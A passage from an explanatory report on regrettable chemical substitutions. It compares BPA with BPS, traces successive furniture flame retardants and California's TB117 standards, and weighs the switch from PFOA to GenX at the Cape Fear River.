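| BPA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BPF | 1.07 | 7–20 | 7–21 |
| BPS | 0.32 | 150–250 | 48–80 |

On this estimate, BPS would have to leach into food at less than about a fiftieth of the rate of BPA to leave people with less estrogenic activity in their blood. The estimate is fairly robust to the scatter in the cell data, since even the lowest recorded potency for BPS (0.01), combined with the lower exposure ratio, gives a figure of 1.5.

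The multiplication counts only estrogenic activity as harm, and the piglets received doses tens of thousands of times higher than people get from food. Human data point the same way, though. Gayrard and colleagues cite experiments in which volunteers swallowed the chemicals, and 28% of the BPS in their blood plasma was in the active form, compared with 0.5% of the BPA. *Are BPA Substitutes as Obesogenic as BPA?* reports an estimate that 62% of swallowed BPS reaches the human bloodstream, close to the figure for pigs. Even so, Pierre-Louis Toutain, who co-wrote the pig study, said in the Royal Veterinary College's *Research reveals dangers of replacement synthetic chemicals* that the toxicological data were insufficient to assess the hazard of BPS.

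The comparison also depends on how the chemical enters the body. A chemical absorbed through the skin bypasses the gut and the first pass through the liver, so BPA loses much of its advantage. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), describes an experiment on four ewes in which swallowed BPA produced only about 3% of the blood exposure produced by injecting the same dose under the skin. The figures for swallowed BPS and BPA may therefore be a poor guide for someone who handles receipts all day. *Dermal Exposure to Bisphenols and Their Analogs* (2026) reports human experiments showing slow, prolonged uptake of BPA through the skin, but the evidence on its substitutes is more limited.

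### What studies of people show

Exposure to the substitutes is well established. In the US national health survey of 2013–14, laboratories found BPA in 96% of urine samples, BPS in 89% and BPF in 67%. The median BPS concentration was 0.37 micrograms per liter, almost the same as in a study of pregnant Dutch women. Morales-Grahl and colleagues report that detection of BPA in people is now falling while detection of BPS and BPF is rising. In the survey, though, the substitutes had added to BPA exposure more than they had replaced it, since nearly everyone still had BPA in their urine.

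Standard urine tests count the active and inactivated forms of BPA and BPS together, and a given amount of BPS in urine probably reflects far more active chemical in the blood than the same amount of BPA. Both chemicals also leave the body quickly. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, a 2011 review, defends experiments in which volunteers cleared half of a BPA dose from the blood in under six hours. A single urine sample is therefore a poor measure of a person's exposure over the months in which a disease develops.

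Evidence of harm in people is much weaker than evidence of exposure, and it doesn't consistently favor BPA or BPS. Thoene and colleagues describe a study that linked higher BPA levels in urine before conception to smaller babies at birth, but found no consistent pattern for BPS. They also report a Chinese study of 1,841 pregnant women that linked gestational diabetes to BPS but not to BPA. Differences in diet or other chemical exposures could explain such correlations. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* (Gherman Lencu, Gerdanovics and colleagues, 2026) concludes that damage to human reproduction is biologically plausible but the evidence for causation remains limited.

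European regulators have classified BPS as toxic to reproduction. This is a judgment about hazard, which they can base on animal studies without evidence that people have been harmed. It is still unknown whether replacing BPA with BPS has made anyone sicker.

### The dispute over BPA itself

It is also unclear how much harm BPA was doing. In 2015 EFSA set a safe limit of 4 micrograms (4,000 nanograms) per kilogram of body weight per day. In 2023 it cut the limit by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms, mainly because of changes in the immune cells of mice. EFSA's 2015 estimate of average adult intake from food, 129 nanograms, is about 3% of the old limit and roughly 650 times the new one.

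Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency disagreed with the cut. They objected to EFSA's method and to treating the immune-cell changes as evidence of harm in people. The German institute proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's. Average intake from the European diet was slightly below the German limit but far above EFSA's.

Three U.S. federal agencies launched an experiment called CLARITY-BPA in 2012 to try to resolve a similar dispute. Government studies, which follow standardized protocols, kept finding BPA safe, while academic laboratories kept reporting effects at low doses. Government researchers gave rats one of five daily doses between 2.5 and 25,000 micrograms per kilogram, starting before birth. Some rats stopped receiving BPA three weeks after birth, and others continued. Government and academic laboratories then examined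 tissues from the same colony without knowing what each animal had received.

The two sides still disagreed. The government study concluded that current exposure is safe. It found more mammary cancers in females given the lowest dose, but its authors considered the result sporadic because it did not recur at higher doses. Academic critics replied that hormones often have effects at low doses that disappear at higher ones. Rogers, who argues for stricter limits, adds that a pilot study found BPA in the blood of untreated rats, and that force-feeding by tube may itself have affected the animals' brains.

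Contamination of the untreated animals would tend to hide real effects, which weakens the reassuring conclusion. But a study that compares many outcomes at five doses will produce some significant results by chance, and an isolated finding at one dose is the kind of result chance would produce. A repeat experiment focused on the lowest dose, with uncontaminated controls, would be more informative than further argument over the existing data.

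The switch can be called regrettable whoever is right about BPA. If EFSA is right, there was good reason to remove BPA, but BPS and BPF may share its effect on the immune system, which the estrogen tests don't measure. If the defenders of BPA are right, removing it achieved little, and the switch exposed people to BPS, which reaches the blood far more easily. By the rough estimate in the table, if an average adult replaced 0.129 micrograms of BPA with the same amount of BPS, the estrogenic effect would equal that of 6 to 10 micrograms of BPA, an amount above even the old, lenient limit. People may well swallow less BPS than that, but someone who considers BPA safe partly because the body inactivates it so efficiently cannot apply that reasoning to BPS.

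## Repeated replacement: flame retardants since the 1970s

Since the 1970s, manufacturers have several times given up one flame retardant because of its harms and adopted another that later came under suspicion, whereas they moved from BPA to its relatives largely in one step. Fire-safety rules kept up the demand for replacements.

### The standard behind the demand

In 1975 California issued Technical Bulletin 117 (TB117), which required the foam inside upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Untreated polyurethane foam is highly flammable. Between 1995 and 1999, fires that started in upholstered furniture still killed an average of 460 Americans a year, according to EPA's *Furniture Flame Retardancy Partnership* (2005). TB117 applied only in California, but many companies made all their American furniture to the California standard rather than run separate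 product lines, according to Brown's *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* (2012).

TB117 did not require chemicals, since manufacturers could pass the flame test by any method. In practice, they mixed flame retardants into the foam, usually compounds of bromine or chlorine, because these were cheap and did not spoil the product. When the foam burns, a brominated retardant releases bromine, which interrupts the reactions with oxygen that spread the flame. Most of these chemicals are not bonded to the foam, so they slowly escape into the air and into household dust, which small children swallow.

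The standard also kept the diversion ratio close to 1. If a manufacturer gave up one retardant, its sofas still had to pass the same test, so nearly all the lost use moved to another retardant. A substitute only slightly more harmful than the original could therefore increase total harm.

### PBBs and the two forms of Tris

Manufacturers used polybrominated biphenyls (PBBs), an early family of brominated retardants, mainly in hard plastics. In 1973 a Michigan chemical company mistakenly shipped PBBs to feed mills in place of a cattle-feed supplement, and people across the state ate contaminated meat and milk before anyone traced the cause. American production of PBBs ended later that decade. *Regrettable replacements*, an overview from Canada's National Collaborating Centre for Environmental Health, describes polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) as the replacement. PBDEs have the same two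 brominated rings as PBBs, but with an oxygen atom between them. That resemblance was a reason for suspicion, but evidence that PBDEs disrupt hormones emerged only in the 1990s.

Another series of substitutions began with children's sleepwear. Federal flammability rules in the early 1970s led manufacturers to treat pajamas with the flame retardant brominated Tris. In January 1977, the chemist Arlene Blum and the biochemist Bruce Ames reported in *Science* that brominated Tris caused mutations in bacteria and might therefore cause cancer. They used a test Ames had devised, in which bacteria cannot grow without a particular nutrient unless a mutation restores their ability to make it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned the treated garments that April.

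Some manufacturers turned to chlorinated Tris, a close relative with chlorine in place of bromine. Within about a year, by 1978, a cheap bacterial test had shown that the compounds the body makes from it also cause mutations, and it disappeared from pajamas. But manufacturers went on using it in furniture, according to *Do flame retardant concentrations change in dust after older upholstered furniture* (Rodgers, Bennett and colleagues, 2021). California did not list it as a carcinogen until 2011, according to the Green Science Policy Institute, a group founded by Blum that campaigns against flame retardants.

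### PentaBDE and the search for a replacement

For decades the main flame retardant in American furniture foam was PentaBDE, a commercial mixture of PBDEs. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* puts its use in the United States and Canada between 1970 and 2004 at about 46,000 metric tons. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* cites house dust measurements in which levels of PentaBDE's components were 7 to 10 times as high in California as elsewhere in the United States and Canada.

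By 2003 it was clear that PBDEs persist in the environment and build up in living things, and studies had started to report possible health effects. The EU banned PentaBDE in 2004, and its only American manufacturer, the Great Lakes Chemical Corporation, stopped production at the end of that year.

Any drop-in substitute had to suit existing factories. American foam plants were built to pump liquids, so a powder would have required new equipment. The chemical also had to survive the heat of making low-density foam without discoloring it, because customers expected white foam even though it would be hidden inside a cushion. EPA noted that slightly yellowed foam resists fire just as well, and that accepting it would have given manufacturers a wider choice of retardants.

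Great Lakes introduced a suitable liquid, Firemaster 550, in 2003. According to *Ligand Binding and Activation of PPARγ by Firemaster® 550*, about 40% of it consists of two brominated compounds, TBB and TBPH. The rest is a mixture of phosphates, including triphenyl phosphate. PentaBDE products usually contained similar phosphates. The brominated compounds were less familiar, although TBPH has the same carbon skeleton as DEHP, a phthalate plasticizer known to harm reproduction.

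### Firemaster 550: the ratings and the later evidence

EPA worked with furniture companies, chemical manufacturers and environmental groups to compare 14 possible replacements for PentaBDE, all nominated by the manufacturers. It published the results in September 2005, nine months after PentaBDE production ended and about two years after Firemaster 550 was introduced. The comparison could therefore influence later purchases but not the original choice of replacement.

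EPA rated each ingredient low, moderate or high for each type of hazard. It rated both brominated ingredients of Firemaster 550 low for cancer, nerve damage and genetic damage, and moderate for harm to reproduction, development and internal organs. Both ingredients were listed under code names to protect trade secrets.

These ratings were based on very little testing. In the detailed profiles of the two ingredients, the entries for nerve damage and genetic damage are blank. The cancer entry reads "uncertain", but the overall cancer rating is still low. The moderate ratings come from comparison with a related compound, and the only test in mammals measured how large a single dose it takes to kill a rat. EPA also rated persistence as low. In one test half the material was gone from water within 3.5 days, but in another only 6% had biodegraded after 28 days, and EPA expected the breakdown products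 to persist.

EPA did disclose which ratings were estimates by italicizing them in its summary table, and it wrote that the most popular replacements would deserve closer study. But readers can easily miss italics, and a blank would have been more accurate than an italic "L" where there were no experimental data. EPA rated chlorinated Tris, which made up nearly all of four of the 14 products, moderate for cancer and genetic damage, partly because it had been tested. Firemaster 550's brominated ingredients therefore looked safer than chlorinated Tris on these two hazards, although they had no test results for either.

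Both products ended up in American homes. *Urinary Tetrabromobenzoic Acid (TBBA) as a Biomarker of Exposure* reports that Firemaster 550 appeared to be the second most common retardant mixture in surveys of foam in couches and baby products. Chlorinated Tris was the most common in newer products, so manufacturers had largely replaced PentaBDE with a chemical whose use in children's pajamas had ended a quarter of a century earlier. By 2012, Brown reports, scientists had found TBB and TBPH in the Arctic, in sewage sludge and in marine mammals near Hong Kong, and by one estimate their levels were doubling every one to two years.

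Evidence on Firemaster 550's health effects in mammals came about a decade after its launch. In a 2013 pilot study, rats exposed to it before birth and while nursing were more anxious, became obese and reached puberty early. The physical effects occurred when the mothers received about 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Baldwin, Phillips and colleagues (2017), in *Sex Specific Placental Accumulation and Behavioral Effects of Developmental Firemaster 550 Exposure*, found that its ingredients accumulate in the placenta and that its effects on behavior differ by sex. *Skeletal effects following developmental flame-retardant exposure are specific to sex* describes changes in rats' bones that also differ between males and females.

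The most recent experiment, *Sex-specific disruption of estrogen receptor alpha (ERα) density in the social brain* (2026), used prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. In earlier work, males exposed during development lost their usual preference for their partner. The new study found that, in siblings of those voles, the number of brain cells with estrogen receptors tended to rise in one region in both sexes and to fall in several others in females.

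These studies are evidence against the low rating for effects on the nervous system, but they don't establish harm in people. Effects that vary by sex, dose and brain region are harder to distinguish from chance. The vole mothers also received injections of at least 500 micrograms a day, a large dose for an animal weighing around 40 grams.

For triphenyl phosphate, the rat doses can be roughly compared with human exposure. The highest level reported in house dust is 1.8 milligrams per gram. A 12-kilogram toddler who swallowed a tenth of a gram of that dust every day would take in 0.015 milligrams per kilogram of body weight daily. Triphenyl phosphate makes up 10–20% of Firemaster 550, so the rat mothers in the 2013 study received 17 to 33 times as much per kilogram. Regulators commonly want human exposure to be at least 100 times lower than a dose that has no effect in animals. The margin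 would be well short of that in homes with the highest dust levels of the chemical, but larger in typical homes.

The rat and vole experiments compared animals exposed to Firemaster 550 with unexposed animals, not with animals given PentaBDE. They therefore don't show which chemical is more harmful, and Firemaster 550 may have been an improvement.

### Do organophosphate esters repeat the PBDE problem?

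Chlorinated Tris and the phosphates in Firemaster 550 belong to a larger family, the organophosphate esters, which also replaced PBDEs in electronics. Blum, Behl and colleagues (2019), in *Organophosphate Ester Flame Retardants*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the change was "likely a regrettable substitution". The lead author is the Arlene Blum of the 1977 paper. Their review includes these comparisons:

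| Measure | PBDEs | Organophosphate esters |
|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes water (nanograms per liter) | 0.05–0.25 | 10–100 |
| Great Lakes sediment (nanograms per gram) | 0.5–6.7 for nine PBDEs; under 4 to over 240 for the main component of decaBDE | about 0.5–50 |
| Indoor air | 0.1–0.6 nanograms per cubic meter at peak use | at least ten times higher |
| Estimated daily intake (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 0.9 (US adults) | 25 for one compound, TCIPP, from food in Australia |
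| Time for the body to clear half | weeks to years | hours to days |

The evidence for widespread exposure to organophosphates is strong. Their levels in Arctic air have far exceeded those of PBDEs at their peak, although scientists had expected organophosphates to stay closer to their source because they break down faster in air. The chlorinated ones dissolve in water, persist there and travel with it. Substitution explains only part of the exposure, because manufacturers also use organophosphates as plasticizers. Dust from American homes in the mid-1990s, well before the PBDE phase-out, already contained similar amounts of organophosphates and PBDEs.

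Even when exposure to a chemical is higher, less of it can build up in the body if the body clears it faster. With steady exposure, the amount in the body is proportional to daily intake multiplied by the time the body takes to clear half. If that time were a year for a PBDE and a day for an organophosphate, the body would hold about one-thirteenth as much of the organophosphate, even with 28 times the intake, as in the table. Fast clearance also makes levels drop soon after exposure stops, but it offers less protection when people take in more every day, because some of the chemical is then always present, including during pregnancy.

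Blum and colleagues compared the concentrations that had toxic effects in laboratory tests with estimated levels in human blood. The two overlapped for triphenyl phosphate and chlorinated Tris, as they did for BDE-47, a main component of PentaBDE. For six other organophosphates, effects appeared only above the estimated human levels, though exposure data were limited.

Studies of people also suggest harm from organophosphates, but they are less conclusive than those on PBDEs. Among 211 women having fertility treatment, those with more of an organophosphate breakdown product in their urine had more failed fertilizations and implantations. Another study linked higher levels in mothers during pregnancy to lower IQ in their children at age seven. Both studies report correlations based on urine samples and have the same weaknesses as the bisphenol studies. For PBDEs, by contrast, a meta-analysis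 found sufficient evidence of an association between early exposure and lower IQ.

A draft Canadian assessment proposed classifying one organophosphate, TCIPP, as toxic but found that another, chlorinated Tris, posed no threat to health at current exposures. Rodgers and colleagues later cited further studies linking organophosphates to asthma and allergies, and *A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry* reports that the EU was considering restrictions on three chlorinated organophosphates. This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that organophosphates were a safe replacement, but it does not show that they are at least as harmful as PBDEs, which the definition of regrettable substitution requires.

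### PBDEs fell while other retardants rose

The fall in PBDE levels is a real gain. *Has Regulatory Action Reduced Human Exposure to Flame Retardants?* (van der Schyff, Kalina and colleagues, 2023) combined 158 studies of PBDEs in breast milk from around the world. In Europe, two main components of PentaBDE declined significantly around the time the restrictions took effect. Another PBDE, which the body clears more slowly, generally leveled off. North America consistently had the highest levels, but few researchers measured them there after 2013.

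Average PBDE levels in British indoor dust fell by 71% between 2015 and 2021, while levels of newer brominated retardants rose by 640%, according to *Impact of Legislation on Brominated Flame Retardant Concentrations*. TBPH, an ingredient of Firemaster 550, roughly quadrupled. Decabromodiphenyl ethane, a close structural relative of the PBDE it replaced, rose twelvefold. These percentages alone don't show whether the combined level rose, because the two groups started from different levels.

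Britain also has some of the world's strictest furniture fire rules. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* explains that the government introduced them in 1988, after annual fire deaths had risen from 506 in 1960 to 1,035 in 1980 as foam replaced natural fillings. Most manufacturers comply by adding flame retardants, and British house dust has some of the highest levels of these chemicals in the world.

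### Removing the need for the chemicals

California broke this pattern of replacement in 2013 by changing its flammability test. The revised standard, TB117-2013, replaced the open flame with a *smolder test*, which checks whether furniture resists a heat source such as a lit cigarette. Manufacturers could pass it with suitable fabrics and barriers, so they could drop one retardant without adopting another. In the formula, the diversion ratio could therefore fall toward zero. The new standard still allowed flame retardants, but in 2015 California began requiring labels that disclose them, and in 2018 it passed a law banning all but small amounts from new furniture. Congress adopted the revised standard nationally in 2020.

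Rodgers and colleagues tested the effect in 42 Northern California households that replaced older furniture, or just its foam, with products made to the new standard. They collected dust before the replacement and 6, 12 and 18 months after. Levels of all seven retardants they analyzed (three PBDEs and four organophosphates) fell in nearly every home. Replacing only the foam also produced significant reductions.

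In a follow-up study, levels of some PBDEs in people's bodies fell by half in just over a year after they replaced old furniture, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Toxic flame retardants in people's bodies drop after replacing old furniture* (2025). Levels fell two to four times more slowly in people who kept their furniture. EWG, an advocacy group that took part in the study, reports in *Ditching older furniture can cut your exposure to some harmful flame retardants* (2025) that organophosphate levels did not change significantly, probably because people also encounter these chemicals in electronics and vehicles.

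Silent Spring Institute calls this the first demonstration of "measurable health benefits" from the 2013 revision, but the study measured chemicals in the body, not health. The whole fall in PBDEs also can't be credited to the revision. Manufacturers had stopped using PentaBDE years earlier, so replacing an old sofa with one made in 2010 under the old standard would have removed the same source of PBDEs. The benefit of the revision is that the new sofa did not have to contain Firemaster 550 or chlorinated Tris instead.

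The main fire-safety objection to the new standard is that its smolder test covers cigarettes but not candles, matches or lighters. Chemtura, the successor to Great Lakes, sued to preserve an open-flame requirement, and a California court rejected the suit in 2014. According to NCCEH, CPSC also had reservations about the standard and recommended more research. The North American firefighters' union supported the change because burning retardants give off toxic gases and firefighters already have a higher risk of cancer.

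The objection matters because upholstered furniture is involved in about a quarter of deaths in American home fires, according to *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance*. How much protection the revision removed depends on how well the old foam worked, and critics had questioned whether the amounts of retardant used in furniture made it much less flammable. Blum and colleagues add that small-scale flame tests may not predict how real fires behave. Comparing deaths and injuries from open-flame fires in furniture made under each standard would provide better evidence than either argument.

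Governments are still reconsidering these rules. Bernstein (2025) reported in *Toxic comeback looms for upholstered furniture* that the US national standard was at risk of being rolled back. Britain consulted on its furniture rules in 2026, and Biomonitoring California (2026), a state program that helped run the furniture study, submitted California's experience as evidence.

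## Exchanging one harmful property for another: long-chain PFAS, short-chain PFAS and GenX

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are thousands of synthetic chemicals with multiple carbon-fluorine bonds. Industry has used them widely since the 1950s, in products such as firefighting foam and stain-resistant textiles. When the two best-known members, PFOA and PFOS, came under pressure, manufacturers chose replacements that mostly leave the body much faster. These substitutes are better than the originals on some measures and worse on others, which makes the switch hard to judge for a reason beyond missing data, the main obstacle with flame retardants.

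The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, and sunlight, water and bacteria rarely break it. In a typical PFAS, a chain of fluorinated carbons repels both water and oil, while a group at one end dissolves in water.

PFOA and PFOS each have eight carbon atoms, and PFAS with longer chains generally stay in the body longer. *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluoroalkyl substances*, a European review, gives average half-lives (the time the body takes to clear half) of 2.3 to 8.5 years for PFOA and 3.1 to 7.4 years for PFOS. The half-life is a few days for PFBA (four carbons) and about a month for PFBS (four) and PFHxA (six). Long-chain PFAS bind to proteins in the blood, and proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes may help hold them in the liver. Short-chain PFAS repel water less, so they dissolve more readily and cling less to soil and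 filters.

### The phase-outs

In May 2000, under pressure from EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS by the end of 2002. Dosunmu and colleagues report that other producers then met the continuing demand, since no law stopped them. In 2006 EPA set up a voluntary program on PFOA with eight companies, including DuPont. According to Wastewater Digest's *EPA, DuPont Agree to Lower PFOA Limit in Water*, the companies committed to cut PFOA in emissions and products by 95% by 2010 and to work toward eliminating it by 2015. The Stockholm Convention, a binding global treaty on persistent pollutants, added PFOS to its list of controlled chemicals in 2009 and PFOA in 2019.

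Shorter-chain PFAS appealed to manufacturers because they did much the same job and were expected to build up less in people. But eight carbons is the best length for surface activity, so users often need more of a shorter compound to get the same performance.

A shorter chain also did not guarantee faster clearance. PFHxS, a six-carbon compound that Dosunmu and colleagues count among the substitutes, has a half-life of roughly 4.7 to 8.5 years, at least as long as that of PFOS. It was added to the treaty in 2022 and comes close to a plain regrettable substitution, but GenX is harder to classify.

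### GenX passed a premarket review

DuPont used PFOA as a processing aid to make fluoropolymers, the plastics in nonstick coatings. GenX is its trade name for a process that makes them without PFOA, and people now use the name for the main chemical in that process, HFPO-DA. HFPO-DA has six carbons, and an oxygen atom interrupts its chain.

DuPont notified EPA of the chemical and its ammonium salt in 2008, as US law required for new chemicals. The company submitted tests of acute toxicity, irritation and genetic damage, along with 28-day studies in rats and mice. EPA's reviewers saw signs of anemia and liver effects in the mice at doses above 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

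The review ended in 2009 with EPA's *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order*, which allowed production under certain conditions. EPA wrote that the data indicated a "different and less toxic profile" than that of PFOA and PFOS. But it expected the chemicals to be highly persistent and said it was "unable to determine" their potential effects on people and the environment. DuPont had to capture, destroy or recycle 99% of the chemicals in its wastewater and air emissions. DuPont also had to supply longer animal tests, including a two-year cancer study, before production passed certain volumes, which EPA blacked out in the public version. EPA set no deadline for tests of how the chemicals behave in soil and sediment.

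EPA wanted the switch to succeed. It applied the existing workplace air limit for PFOA's ammonium salt to the substitute, to "level the playing field" and allow the new chemical into the market.

### What the review missed

Fayetteville Works, a DuPont plant in North Carolina, stands on the Cape Fear River upstream of Wilmington. Scientists identified GenX in the river in the summer of 2012, before DuPont transferred the GenX business to a new company, Chemours, in 2015. EPA (2021) cites sampling from 2013 that found an average of 631 parts per trillion of GenX in the treated water of one drinking-water plant. In 2014, levels hardly fell as water passed through that plant's treatment steps, which included ozone and biological carbon filters.

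Many residents first learned of the contamination from a newspaper in June 2017. That month Chemours agreed to capture its process wastewater, and levels of related compounds in the river fell rapidly. North Carolina also sued the company, and the two reached a first partial settlement that September, according to a summary from the Southern Environmental Law Center.

The premarket review assessed toxicity fairly well. Under the consent order, DuPont completed a mouse study in 2010 that EPA now uses as the basis for its safety value. That study gave the same no-effect dose as the 28-day study, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. The review's larger failure was in assessing exposure. According to the order, DuPont collected waste containing the chemicals and sent it to an off-site incinerator, but Chemours later told state officials that GenX had been entering the Cape Fear for several decades as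 a byproduct of other processes. The published order also estimates doses for workers but not for people who drink the water downstream.

The Cape Fear River case is weaker evidence about substitution than its fame suggests, because some of the GenX in the river would have been there even if nobody had replaced PFOA, and it is unclear how much.

Blood tests came too late to settle how much GenX people had absorbed, although they at first suggested it was little. Researchers sampled 344 Wilmington residents from November 2017 and found no GenX above their reporting limit. *Targeted Biomonitoring for GenX and Other Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* reports the same result for 30 exposed North Carolina residents in 2018. Chemours (2021) estimated the half-life of GenX at about 81 hours, using blood from 25 factory workers before and after a weekend off. At that rate, more than 40 half-lives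 passed in the five months between the new controls and the first Wilmington samples, enough to remove any trace of GenX, while PFOA would have fallen by 12% at most.

The 81-hour figure is rough. Chemours used only samples with measurable GenX at both times, which leaves out the people who cleared it fastest, so the true average may be shorter.

Cheng, Teagle and colleagues (2025), in *Historical Blood Serum Samples from Wilmington, North Carolina*, analyzed 119 samples that a health study had stored between 2010 and 2016. They detected GenX in 20% of them, at up to 15 nanograms per milliliter. Two much smaller molecules, PFMOAA and trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), had the highest medians, at 42 and 17 nanograms per milliliter, compared with 14 for PFOS and 6.2 for PFOA. Molecules this small accumulate poorly, but these two made up 95% of the PFAS measured in the city's water, so people's blood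 still contained a lot of them. Standard tests had not included either one, partly because scientists considered such short chains a lower concern.

The 2009 order covered only GenX and its salt, so even perfect compliance would have left PFMOAA and TFA in the river. Other fluorinated compounds from the plant last much longer in the body than GenX does. In *Estimation of the Half-Lives of Recently Detected Per- and Polyfluorinated Alkyl Ethers*, Wallis, Kotlarz and colleagues (2023) estimated the half-life of one of them at 127 days.

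### Two verdicts on toxicity in three years

In 2021 EPA set a reference dose for GenX, meaning a daily intake it considers safe over a lifetime, of 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. It started from the mouse dose of 0.1 milligrams and estimated an equivalent human dose of 0.01 milligrams, or 10,000 nanograms. It then divided by 10 because people differ in sensitivity, by 3 for remaining differences between mice and people, by 10 because the mouse study was short, and by 10 for missing studies, including studies of immune effects:

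10,000 ÷ (10 × 3 × 10 × 10) ≈ 3 nanograms per kilogram per day

EPA's 2016 reference dose for PFOA was 20 nanograms. GenX therefore looked about seven times as toxic as PFOA, and *GenX uptake by wheat and rice in flooded and non-flooded soils* described it as apparently more hazardous. The difference came from a data gap rather than worse test results. Without the last factor of 10, the value for GenX would have been 33 nanograms, slightly more lenient than PFOA's.

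The comparison reversed in 2024, when EPA cut the reference dose for PFOA to 0.03 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, largely because of studies in people. By that measure, PFOA is about 100 times as toxic as GenX.

Regulators have greatly lowered the level of PFOA they accept in drinking water. In January 2009, the year it approved GenX, EPA set a provisional health advisory of 400 parts per trillion for PFOA (EPA, 2009). North Carolina's 2017 health goal for GenX was 140 parts per trillion. The federal limits set in 2024 are 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and 10 for GenX, and the gap would be wider if laboratories could reliably measure PFOA at levels much below 4.

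EPA's reference dose for GenX remains disputed. In its *Request for Correction of GenX Chemicals Toxicity Assessment* (2022), Chemours asked EPA to withdraw its assessment, arguing that it significantly overstated the risk to people. EPA had concluded that the liver damage did not come from a process peculiar to rodents. North Carolina's reference dose, based on the same no-effect dose in mice, is 100 nanograms, 33 times EPA's. There is still little human evidence to settle the dispute, and *Exposure duration shapes GenX-induced transcriptomics responses in 3D HepG2/C3A spheroids*, a 2026 paper, calls the long-term health effects insufficiently characterized.

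### Was the switch regrettable?

| Property | PFOA | GenX | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in the body | 2.3–8.5 years | about 81 hours | GenX |
| Persistence in the environment | extreme | no biodegradation seen in tests | neither |
| Mobility in water | mobile | very soluble, binds weakly to soil | probably PFOA |
| Removal from drinking water | activated carbon works | hardly fell at a Cape Fear plant; under 10 parts per trillion after treatment in West Virginia | probably PFOA |
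| EPA reference dose (nanograms per kilogram per day; higher is less toxic) | 20 in 2016, 0.03 in 2024 | 3 in 2021 | GenX, since 2024 |
| Amount needed | eight carbons is the best length | shorter substitutes often need more | probably PFOA |

Because PFOA has a much longer half-life, someone who swallowed the same amount of either chemical every day would end up with roughly 250 to 900 times as much PFOA as GenX in their body. The 2024 reference doses imply that GenX is about 0.01 times as harmful as PFOA per unit swallowed. This is only a rough guide, since reference doses are cautious thresholds for different effects, but it suggests that GenX would still be less harmful overall even if users needed several times as much of it. With the 2016 reference dose for PFOA, GenX would instead appear about 7 times as harmful. The switch looks better now than it did at first because of later research,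 most of it on PFOA, which manufacturers had already given up.

At DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia, GenX replaced PFOA, according to EPA. In 2006 DuPont agreed to offer clean water or treatment to neighbors whose water contained at least 500 parts per trillion of PFOA. Environmental Protection's *Consent Order Sets Interim Drinking Water Standard for Teflon Chemical* (2006) quotes the plant's manager as saying that activated carbon had removed PFOA in three water districts. Tests of nearby public water systems in 2018 found at most 81 parts per trillion of GenX before treatment and none above the detection limit of 10 parts per trillion afterwards. The switch appears to have benefited those neighbors, although EPA alleges that the plant has since exceeded its discharge limits.

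People downstream of Fayetteville Works have much less reason to call the change an improvement. A 70-kilogram adult who drank two liters of water a day at the 2013 average concentration would have taken in 18 nanograms of GenX per kilogram of body weight a day, six times EPA's reference dose. Their water utility's existing equipment also barely removed the compound.

Future water users may also be worse off, because GenX persists in the environment. Contaminated groundwater near Fayetteville Works carries an estimated 32 kilograms of PFAS a year into five tributaries of the Cape Fear River. One study estimated that only 2.5% of the plant's airborne GenX settles within 150 kilometers, and other researchers have found it in Arctic surface water. If concentrations keep rising, GenX's short half-life in the body will be less of an advantage.

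On present evidence, replacing PFOA with GenX was a partial gain and doesn't meet the definition of a regrettable substitution. The case for calling it one rests mainly on persistence, which the switch did not solve, and on discharges that better controls could have prevented. Weak controls also make the harm easier to foresee, which supports Cordner and colleagues' objection to the word "regrettable".

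### Falling levels in whales, less clearly in people

A Harvard study of North Atlantic pilot whales gives the most encouraging evidence on the phase-outs as a whole. The researchers tested samples collected between 1986 and 2023 for total organic fluorine, a measure that includes PFAS that standard tests miss. Mongabay (2026) reports that levels rose until about 2011 and then fell by more than 60%. The decline began about a decade after the phase-outs because ocean currents take that long to carry the chemicals into the open North Atlantic.

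Four older PFAS, all phased out in North America and Europe, made up more than 75% of the contamination in the whales in every year of the study, and their levels dropped. One replacement, C4 FASA, kept increasing (Mongabay, 2026), but too little to cancel the decline. If total fluorine is a fair measure of harm, restrictions left the whales better off even though a substitute was accumulating. Environmental Health News' *Declining PFAS levels in seabird eggs reflect impact of regulatory action* describes a similar decline in the eggs of northern gannets.

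Total organic fluorine in human blood has not fallen in the same way, although levels of PFOA and PFOS have. Newer PFAS seem to stay closer to where people make and use them, so whales far out at sea may be benefiting more than people are. Some medicines also contain fluorine, which makes the human totals harder to interpret. Data on GenX itself are limited. *Absorption and Tissue Distribution of Environmental Pollutant HFPO-DA* cites blood surveys in Anniston, Alabama, in which the share of samples with detectable GenX rose from 4.4% in 2005 to 8.9% in 2014. The 2005 survey took place before DuPont began switching to GenX.

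### How regulation contributed

Dosunmu and colleagues argue that regulators unwittingly helped spread the substitutes. EPA declared its PFOA program a success, citing the companies' move to alternatives, although data on their safety were lacking. Short phase-out periods also push firms to choose replacements quickly, while a long-term toxicity test takes years and is expensive for a chemical that a firm still makes in small amounts. If the test shows the chemical is toxic, the firm has to restart its search.

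European rules have a similar weakness. ECHA checks that a registration is complete and then issues a registration number, before anyone has evaluated the science in detail. Companies have registered at least 531 PFAS this way. The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006 but continued to restrict PFAS one substance at a time until five countries proposed restricting the whole family in 2023.

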